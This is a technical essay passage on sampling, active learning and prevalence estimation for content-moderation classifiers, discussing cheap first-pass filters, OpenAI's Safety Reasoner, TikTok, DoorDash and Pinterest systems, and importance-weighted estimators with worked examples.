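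Karamcheti and colleagues traced this to the questions the methods tended to select. They recorded a model's confidence in the correct answer each time it saw a training example. For some examples, confidence stayed low throughout training, which means the model never learned them. Many of these came in groups, which they call collective outliers, such as questions that require reading text in the image, questions that need outside knowledge, and vague questions with several right answers. Uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them because the model stays uncertain, but the model can't learn from them, so the labels are wasted. When they removed these examples from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels.

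One dataset also left little room for any selection method to improve accuracy. Labelling the second half of its 400,000 questions raised accuracy by only 2 points.

Moderation also has collective outliers, such as comments that can't be understood without the video. The crowd workers and models in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* were given only the text of each comment, and the expert noted that some references were impossible to establish without the video. A comment such as "send them all back" may be about immigrants or about faulty phones. If a student model is given only text, its score for such comments may stay near 0.5 however many labels it gets, and uncertainty sampling will keep selecting more of them.

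An operator could cap the number of items taken from any group that remains uncertain after several rounds, or give the student the missing context. Removing the group altogether is riskier, because it could be a new kind of violation that the student has only begun to recognise and that may need a few hundred more labels before the scores start to change.

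## What a cheap first filter keeps from being labelled

In the TikTok study, a cheap model discarded nine comments in ten before two larger models labelled the rest. Several services permanently run a similar filter, or gate, which is a small, fast model that scores all traffic and passes only the items that seem worth a closer look to a more expensive model. This removes most of the cost. But items with low scores are not reviewed or labelled, so nothing corrects the gate when a low score is wrong.

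### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open versions of an approach OpenAI developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal policy-reading model. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those behind the Moderation API pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. OpenAI describes these classifiers as high-recall, meaning that they should pass on nearly everything relevant, usually along with much that is irrelevant.

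The gates exist because the reviews take a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI doesn't break the figure down, and Safety Reasoner is also used for other work, such as checking generated images and video step by step. If all of the 16% went to reviewing a tenth of the content, reviewing everything would take ten times as much compute, or 160 units for every 84 used for other work, and safety reasoning would account for about two-thirds of the total.

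Safety Reasoner's verdicts would also need checking before anyone used them as training labels. It got only 52.2% of items fully right in the strict multi-policy test described earlier, from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), while gpt-5-thinking got 43.2%. Well-trained classifiers can still outperform the open models, so an operator has reason to keep improving the gates. However, these documents do not describe retraining the gates on Safety Reasoner's labels.

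A first filter that selects content by topic is safer than one that selects likely violations. A new way of misusing biology is still about biology, so a topic classifier may pass it even if nothing in the training data resembled it. This doesn't work for threats and scams, which have no common topic.

The gate can also delay a policy change. OpenAI can update the policy that Safety Reasoner applies faster than it could retrain a classifier, but the gate in front of Safety Reasoner is a trained classifier. Suppose a revised self-harm policy covers online fasting challenges, but the gate scores posts about them near zero. The revision has no effect on those posts until someone retrains the gate.

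### A gate that learns from what it passes

Suppose an operator retrains the gate on the policy-reading model's labels, and in one round the gate passes the 50,000 highest-scoring items from a pool of 1,000,000.

| Content | Items in the pool | Items the gate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar violations | 500 | 490 |
| A new form of violation | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless content | 999,400 | 49,510 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

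The policy-reading model labels the 50,000 items and finds 490 violations. After retraining, the gate distinguishes familiar violations from harmless lookalikes better, but it has learned nothing about the new form, which scores near zero again in the next round. If the operator adds some rejected items to the training set as presumed harmless examples, the gate may learn to score the new form even lower.

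The operator would measure the gate's recall on labelled items as 100%, because every labelled violation is one that the gate passed. Its true recall is 490 out of 600, or 82%. The operator could detect the problem with a separate test set only if that set included the new form.

Improving the first filter can make it miss more new forms of violation. Once it ranks familiar violations more accurately, the operator can raise the threshold and send fewer items to the large model without losing any known violation. But new forms that the lower threshold would have let through by accident no longer reach the model.

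### What TikTok and DoorDash disclose

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate at TikTok that compares each new video's embedding with those of "seed videos", a bank of representative high-risk examples. A clustering algorithm or human annotators choose the seeds. The gate filters out 97.5% of traffic, and a larger multimodal model judges the rest. The labels came from people. The larger model's moderation training set has about 100,000 examples and matches the mix of videos that the gate passes. The 50,000 test videos are a random sample of what the gate passes.

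The test therefore measures only the larger model. If the gate passed 80% of violations to the model and the model caught 90% of those, the system would catch 72%, but the test would show 90%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may miss violations. In live trials the system acted on 41% more content with higher precision, so it evidently found violations that its predecessor had missed, but the 41% figure doesn't measure how many it still misses.

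A bank of seeds makes the gate easy to repair, because adding one video of a new kind lets similar videos through without retraining. But someone has to find that video, and if the seeds come only from videos that already passed the gate, the gate will keep excluding the kinds it already misses, as a classifier would.

A filter can also be used within the labelling process. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using large models offline to label training data for the smaller models that run on TikTok's live traffic. In the best version, a large classifier labels each video first, and an agent relabels those to which the classifier gives a probability that is neither very high nor very low. The agent is a language model that can look up labelled precedents, consult longer definitions and zoom in on parts of a frame.

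On a test set with 737 sexually suggestive videos, the classifier alone caught 47% of them, and the classifier and agent together caught 75%. Each of the about 180 missed videos either never reached the agent, because the classifier was confident it was harmless, or reached the agent and was misjudged. The overall scores don't show how many videos were missed for each reason. Sending the agent videos from a wider range of classifier scores would help with the classifier's mistakes, while the agent's mistakes call for better definitions or precedents.

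DoorDash, a delivery company, went further and trained its own gate on data from an earlier cascade that screened chat between couriers and customers (Pereira, 2025, *SafeChat*). In that cascade, a free moderation API cleared about 90% of messages and a fast language model cleared most of the rest. The remaining 0.2% or so went to a more precise model, which scored them for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, the team had about 10 million data points for training the gate, which replaced both the API and the fast model and handles 99.8% of messages alone.

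Pereira gives no rule for choosing the training messages. In a 2026 talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira puts the volume at over 4 million messages a day. At that rate, 10 million messages is less than three days of chat, so the team probably kept only part of several months' traffic or began with a limited rollout. If the training set included messages that the API had cleared, any abuse the API missed was labelled "safe". For example, if the API had cleared 9 million of the messages and 1 in 10,000 of these was abusive, 900 abusive messages would have trained the gate to let abuse through. If the set left out everything the API had cleared, the gate would have had few examples of the most ordinary messages.

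The switch also reduced the share of messages that a language model reads. According to the 2025 figures, that share fell from about 10% to 0.2%, or from 400,000 to 8,000 messages a day at the volume given in the talk. The talk puts the new system's share only at under 10%. According to the talk, the gate's training data also came from an earlier analysis with a free moderation API, rather than from the full cascade. In both accounts, an outside API's verdicts shaped what the gate learned.

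DoorDash has trained the gate nine times. If the later versions were trained on the language model's labels, DoorDash runs the loop described above. The gate currently sends a message to the language model only when the message's unsafe score exceeds 0.5. If the scores are well calibrated, a message scored 0.4 has a 40% chance of being unsafe but goes through without review. Labelling a sample of messages scored between 0.1 and 0.5 would be a cheap way to find some of the gate's mistakes, though not the unsafe messages it scores near zero.

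### Random items that bypass the gate

To find mistakes near zero, an operator can add a random slice that bypasses the gate. Suppose the budget allows 700 random labels a round, and a new form of harm makes up 1 item in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one example in a round is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%, so the average wait is about 15 rounds. Half of all waits would end within 10 rounds, but about 1 in 20 would last more than 42. With weekly rounds, the average is three and a half months. A single example is also too few to train on, and collecting 20 this way would take about 286 rounds.

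When the labeller is a model, the slice can be much larger. If each label cost one cent, 30,000 random labels would cost $300 and give a 95% chance of finding at least one example in each round. Reviewing false alarms would then become the bottleneck. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 100 items, as assumed earlier, a person would have to read about 300 false alarms to find roughly three real violations.

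The policy must also cover the new form of harm. If no clause describes it, the policy-reading model may label the example harmless, and nobody will notice that the random slice contained it. A person who reads a few dozen random items without consulting the policy might catch a common new harm, but is very unlikely to catch one that occurs once in 10,000 items.

When DoorDash tested an outside service for flagging images, it ran every image through the service for two weeks. People reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones, which could show what the service missed. Pereira reports that the service raised too many false alarms to use, but doesn't give the size of the unflagged sample or the number of violations in it.

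### Harms too rare for the sample

A random sample with no violations is weak evidence that a harm is absent. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 items is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 0.1%, which would mean 4,000 violations a day on a service with 4 million daily messages. If the labeller detects only half of the violations, the bound doubles to about 0.2%.

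OpenAI's 2022 figures show how easily this could happen. At the rates that Markov and colleagues found in user prompts, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no self-harm about 30% of the time and no threatening hate about 60% of the time. Larger samples lower the bound only in proportion to their size. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless items in a row, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million, or $30,000 in labels at one cent each. (The Pinterest system described in the next section also estimates how much is missed, but with better-chosen samples.)

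When someone can describe a suspected harm, searching for it takes far fewer labels than waiting for it to turn up. The operator turns the description into an embedding and retrieves the items closest to it, regardless of the score the gate gave them. Suppose a new form of harm accounts for 100 items in a pool of 1,000,000, and 20 of them are among the 500 nearest items. The harm would be 400 times as common in those 500 items as in the whole pool, an enrichment of 400. A random sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of including even one example.

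In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search when labelling attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. They wanted to sort the attacks by technique, and some techniques were rare. The labelling tool works as follows.

1. A person labels random prompts until there are a few positive and negative examples of a technique. If random sampling fails to find any, the person searches for prompts whose embeddings resemble that of a chosen text.
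2. The tool trains a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on the embeddings of the labelled prompts.
3. It picks the unlabelled prompt nearest the decision boundary, the person labels it, and the classifier retrains.

The person labels 100 to 200 prompts per technique. Pfister and colleagues don't report how often they needed the search or how well it worked, so the tool is an example of the method but doesn't show whether the method works.

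Their tool also starts with a crude filter. Embedding and rescoring all 279,000 prompts seemed impractical, so they sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 18 combinations of game settings, mostly taking no more than two per player in a level. This subset of 18,000 is about 6% of the full set. If a technique appeared in only 10 prompts and the sampling were uniform, there would be about an even chance that the subset contained none of them, and then no search of it could find the technique.

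*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) searched a much larger pool, of images instead of text. Volunteers each built a classifier for one visual concept, such as gourmet tuna, and supplied the labels themselves. They first wrote phrases for what the concept includes, such as "seared tuna", and for things easily confused with it, such as "canned tuna". The system retrieved the 100 images nearest each phrase, and the volunteer labelled a random 100 from the combined results. Uncertainty sampling then chose further batches of 100 from 10 million images.

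Labelling a batch took just under three minutes on average, and finding the next one took a few minutes on a desktop computer because the system reused stored embeddings. After five minutes, the classifiers could outperform a simple ranking of images by their similarity to the concept's name. The description is therefore best used to find the first examples, after which the classifiers can learn from labels.

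The phrases for confusable things would also help in moderation. An operator looking for posts that sell stolen accounts could also search for posts that warn people about such sales. Otherwise, nearly all the first labels might be positive, and the classifier would learn to flag any post about selling stolen accounts.

In text search, unlike image search, the embedding of a description such as "coded threats against a neighbour" may lie closer to a news report about such threats than to the threats themselves. Searching with an imitation of an offending post may work better, and a language model can write one, as it would for synthetic training data. But an embedding that mainly captures topic can still miss a threat disguised as a remark about gardening. Someone also has to suspect the harm before searching for it, so this method complements the random slice but can't replace it.

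### Small languages

Non-English text made up about 5% of OpenAI's 2022 training set, and Markov and colleagues had not yet rigorously evaluated the classifier on it, since most of their traffic was in English. At that share, a batch of 2,000 labels, like those in their experiment, would include 100 for all non-English languages combined. A random batch of that size would include about two messages in a language with 0.1% of traffic. If 0.03% of that language's messages were threatening hate, the same rate as in OpenAI's random sample, finding one example would take about 3.3 million random labels.

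A gate that learned mostly from English may give low scores to nearly everything in a small language. With a single threshold, violations in that language would then go unreviewed while similar ones in English would be reviewed. The operator could instead set a separate threshold for each language so that, for example, the top 5% of items in every language get a review. This helps only if the gate can rank items within the language better than chance.

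The operator can also draw a separate random sample from each language. Labelling 3,000 messages in each of 50 languages would cost $1,500 at one cent per label. These samples would reveal a harm that affects 1% of messages in one language but is rare elsewhere. If a harm affects only 0.03% of messages in a language, however, that language's sample would contain about one example on average. Sorting messages by language is also unreliable when people mix languages. In the Gandalf data, the labelling tool kept selecting borderline cases such as a prompt that begins in English and continues in Arabic written with Latin letters and digits.

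Policy-reading models may be weaker in small languages too. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on translated general-knowledge questions, and it scored 83.5% in German, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions that this test measures chat performance and doesn't directly assess classification under a policy. Still, the gap is large enough to justify having Yoruba speakers audit some of the Yoruba labels before a student model trains on them.

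### Products and users not yet present

Sampling can't find harms in a product that has not launched or among users who have not joined. DoorDash's chat messages could show how people insult each other in writing, but they contained no photographs or spoken abuse. Pereira reports that other teams later asked for checks on profile pictures, names at signup and food reviews, each of which has its own kinds of violation.

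A launch is therefore a good time to review more than usual. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and spends more compute on Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in production. DoorDash first ran voice moderation on all calls without automatic action, and people reviewed the flagged calls until the results were reliable. That review could correct false alarms but would have missed any call the system failed to flag. Both companies' caution also applies mainly to the first users, and people who misuse a product may arrive months later, after the operator has relaxed the checks.

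User reports can reveal these later problems because they don't depend on the gate's score. A customer who receives a threat in unfamiliar slang can report it the same day, before a random sample happens to include it. DoorDash found that incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly 50% after SafeChat's introduction. An operator could look up the chats related to the remaining incidents and label the messages that the gate had cleared, which would spend the labelling budget on known failures of the system.

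But reports cover only harms that someone wants to report. A person who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm is unlikely to complain about getting it, and neither party to an illegal sale has much reason to report the other. Some users also report posts because they dislike them, so reported posts need labelling like any other items. The reporting option must also be available on messages that the gate has cleared, or the reports will have the same gaps as the gate.

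Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, doesn't need any traffic, so it can start before a product launches. Testers can write messages for the product and keep the violations that the gate scores near zero, which are training examples the loop would not have supplied. They should also run these violations through the policy-reading model directly. If the model recognises them, only the gate needs fixing. If it doesn't, retraining the gate would just send the model more items to misjudge.

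Markov and colleagues had OpenAI's own staff test each new version of their classifier in this way, but called the practice "not a scalable approach" and planned a pipeline and a specialised interface to make it more efficient. The Gandalf game shows that a crowd can supply many attacks, but its players prove that an attack worked by entering the right password. When moderating hate speech or scams, someone still has to judge whether each message breaks the policy. Because testers choose what to write, their results can show that a gap exists but not how often it affects real users' messages.

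## Pinterest: sampling that also measures what was missed

An operator whose gate never sends low-scoring items for labeling needs another way to estimate how many of them violate policy. Pinterest, where users share images and videos, has published a sampling method that can do this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that samples likely violations more often than other content, has a multimodal language model label the sample, and then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating how common violations are. The system has run daily for over a year.

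The system measures prevalence by views:

θ = views of violating items / views of all items

A violating Pin with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view.

Pinterest doesn't rely on user reports for this figure, because many harms go unreported and rare ones produce too few reports to track statistically. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, though they give no coefficient.

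### Built to measure harm, not to train classifiers

Dobi and colleagues state that Pinterest uses the labels "exclusively for aggregate measurement", and they do not report that it trains a classifier on them. Experts also examine widely viewed violations that recur in consecutive daily samples. They use false detections to improve the labelling prompt and the gold set (test items labelled by experts), and they pass new threats on to enforcement.

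Pinterest's use of the labels in its product experiments is the closest to training. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate what share of views belongs to a content category in each score range of an existing cheap model. This converts the model's scores into prevalence estimates without changing the model.

An older VentureBeat article, *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation*, describes a separate source of training data. People reviewed millions of Pins that came from user reports and model-based sampling.

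### How the system draws its sample

Each item gets a weight based on its views C and its risk score s from Pinterest's existing safety models:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect the weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the weight is roughly views times score. The small constant ε gives even an item scored 0 some chance of selection. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

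Suppose two Pins have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.01. Their weights are about 900 and 10. In a single draw, an item's chance p of being selected is its weight divided by the total weight.

The pool can contain tens of millions of items a day, so Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data and doesn't need to know the total weight in advance. For each item, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates a key:

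key = −ln(U) / w

It keeps the m items with the smallest keys, where m is the labelling budget. A new item replaces the kept item with the largest key if its own key is smaller. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (2010) gives an equivalent version that keeps the largest values of U^(1/w). When two items are compared, each one's chance of having the better key is proportional to its weight, so the first Pin has the better key 900 times out of 910.

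The largest key still in the sample at the end, τ, gives each item's approximate chance of selection:

π ≈ 1 − exp(−wτ)

If τ is 0.001, the Pin scored 0.9 has a 59% chance of being sampled and the Pin scored 0.01 has a 1% chance. Pinterest stores τ and the weights of the sampled items so analysts can recalculate these chances later.

### Undoing the tilt

The sample contains too many high-scoring items, and the estimator corrects for this by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. With Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise, the estimate is

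θ̂ = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

summed over the sampled items. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out and each item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). The Pin scored 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as the one scored 0.9. (Strictly, this formula is for samples that can include an item twice. For a reservoir sample, π replaces p.)

For the confidence interval, Dobi and colleagues calculate a residual for each sampled item, e = (C × Y − θ̂ × C) / p. If ē is the average residual and X̂ is the average of C / p, then

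variance ≈ Σ(e − ē)² / (X̂² × m × (m − 1))

and the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 × √variance.

### A worked example

Suppose a service has a million views, which its classifier divides into two groups, and the labeller judges 500 from each without errors.

| Group | Views | Violations | Labels | Violations found, on average | Views per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 500 | 100 | 20 |
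| Low-risk | 990,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 500 | 0.5 | 1,980 |

Without weighting, about 10% of the sampled items are violations. The weighted estimate is (100 × 20 + 0.5 × 1,980) / 1,000,000, or 0.299%, which equals the true prevalence.

That is only the average, since each sample contains a whole number of violations. The next table shows individual results when the high-risk labels include exactly 100 violations, with intervals from the formula above. The last column gives the estimated recall of a gate that passes only the high-risk views. The true recall is 67%.

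| Low-risk violations found | Chance | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.20% | 0.16–0.24% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.40% | 0.01–0.79% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.60% | 0.05–1.15% | 34% |

Each low-risk violation in the sample adds 1,980 views to the estimate, so finding one doubles it. This makes the estimate least stable for the violations the classifier misses. The most common result, a sample with no low-risk violations, is also the most misleading, because it has the narrowest interval and that interval excludes the true value. Pinterest checks for days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate, and experts review those violations before anyone accepts an alert. This review catches false jumps, but it can't catch the underestimate that results when the sample contains no low-risk violations.

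Finding more violations doesn't make the estimate correspondingly more precise. The sample has an enrichment of about 34, but its estimate is only as precise as one from 1,500 random labels. The low-risk group accounts for 98% of the variance. The most precise split would give that group about 887 of the 1,000 labels, but reduce the number of violations found from about 100 to 24. An operator who wants both training examples and a good estimate therefore has to compromise.

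A larger labeling budget makes the estimate much more precise. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. With 50,000 labels drawn from a proportionally larger pool, the example would yield about 25 low-risk violations, and the standard error would fall from 0.14 to 0.02 percentage points.

### Sampling efficiency

Adding risk scores to the weights multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas over a year of production, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence confidential. To show how the score exponent γ affects precision, they use a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 labels. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative, expressed here as a share of the labels.

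| γ | Violations in sample | Width of interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | not given | about 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | about 1% |

At γ = 4, the sample contains the most violations but gives the worst estimate, because a few items that were very unlikely to be selected dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

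They also simulated a risk model that had become less accurate. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by 63% in the worst case. However, the simulation hardly tests violations that the model scores very low. Its score distributions imply that only about 3 in a million violations would score below 0.1, rising to 1.5% with the least accurate model. A new form of harm that always scores near zero would be much harder to measure.

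Xu and colleagues' data show that score weighting can leave far fewer labels for low-scoring content, which makes its violation rate less certain. With sampling by views, about 80% of the sample scored below 0.1. With score weighting, each of the ten score ranges got at least about 7% of the sample. In a sample of 10,000, the lowest range could get as few as 700 labels instead of 8,000. If none of them were violations, the 95% upper bound on that range's violation rate would be about 0.43% instead of 0.04%, treating the labels as a random sample of the range. Undetected violations in that range could then make up as much as 0.34% of all views, instead of 0.03%.

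### Errors in the labels

The weights magnify labelling errors too. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless views, the system measures

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Dobi and colleagues describe a case where the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. With the 1% false-alarm rate assumed in earlier examples, the measured prevalence in the worked example would be about 1.3% instead of 0.3%, even if the labeller missed nothing.

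If r and f are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true value:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors r and f. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the bias gets close to the smallest change the metric should detect. Estimating a very small f requires checking many harmless items. In the worked example, it would take less work for a person to check all five or six low-risk views the model flagged, but this wouldn't find the violations the model missed.

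Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority votes of three human reviewers. It then sends a random part of each day's sample to people, using the same selection probabilities, so that the measured error rates reflect what users see. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two further checks. Testing the labeller on the newest gold-set items shows whether it copes with changing content. Retesting the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set shows whether something in the system has broken.

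In two policy areas, a majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 F1 points below a single trained reviewer, measured against expert labels. Individual models varied more, with recall in the first area ranging from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above.

These results support Pinterest's claim that the labels are about as good as a reviewer's, but they don't show whether f is low enough. In the first area, the models' vote lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.7 points, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless gold-set items. When the true prevalence is 0.1%, an f of just 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate. The gold set includes many difficult cases by design, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably much lower, but Pinterest doesn't publish it.

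### What a training pipeline can borrow

A training pipeline can use the same principle by giving every item a known, non-zero chance of selection and recording that chance. Suppose an operator can label 10,000 items from a pool of 1,000,000. It could label the 9,000 most uncertain items and a random sample of 1,000 from the other 991,000. The first 9,000 were certain to be selected, so each counts once. Each randomly sampled item had a 1-in-991 chance of selection, so it counts 991 times. Weighted this way, the labels give an unbiased estimate of prevalence in the whole pool, provided they are correct.

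If the operator instead uses all 10,000 labels on the most uncertain items, it cannot make such an estimate, because the other 990,000 items had no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for that.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that almost any selection rule can meet this requirement. At each step, the system can pick a random item with a small probability and otherwise pick the item the rule scores highest. Alternatively, it can turn the rule's scores into selection probabilities. The Federal Reserve's lottery already comes close, because an item has no chance of selection only if the student gives one class a probability of 1. The operator would need to save the student's score at the time of selection, since retraining changes it.

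When labels are drawn one at a time and the chances change between draws, simply dividing by the latest chance gives a biased estimate. For a pool of N items and a budget of M labels, Farquhar and colleagues give the item drawn m-th, with chance q at that step, the weight

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

With random selection, every weight is 1. The method can estimate a classifier's error rate as well as prevalence, but the operator should not train the classifier on the labels used to estimate its error rate.

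The weights are less useful for training than for evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved a linear regression but left small image-recognition networks about the same or slightly worse. The bias from selecting difficult examples partly offset the networks' tendency to overfit. In the worked example, weighted training would also give a low-risk item 99 times the influence of a high-risk one, so a single wrong label could do the classifier a lot of harm. An operator can train on unweighted labels and keep the weights for evaluation.

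Model predictions can make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses them to account for the predictable part of a classifier's errors, so the labels only have to correct the rest. The method needed fewer labels than existing methods on tabular and image data. It would help less with violations that a moderation classifier misses if the predictions came from that same classifier. When the classifier scores a violation near 0, the correction is nearly 1, and the weight still multiplies it by 1,980.

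Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) point out in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that poor uncertainty scores can make an estimate worse than one from random sampling. They propose mixing uncertainty-based and random selection according to how reliable the scores are. For a student model that must detect a new kind of harm, this suggests selecting a larger share at random, though this would yield fewer violations to train on.
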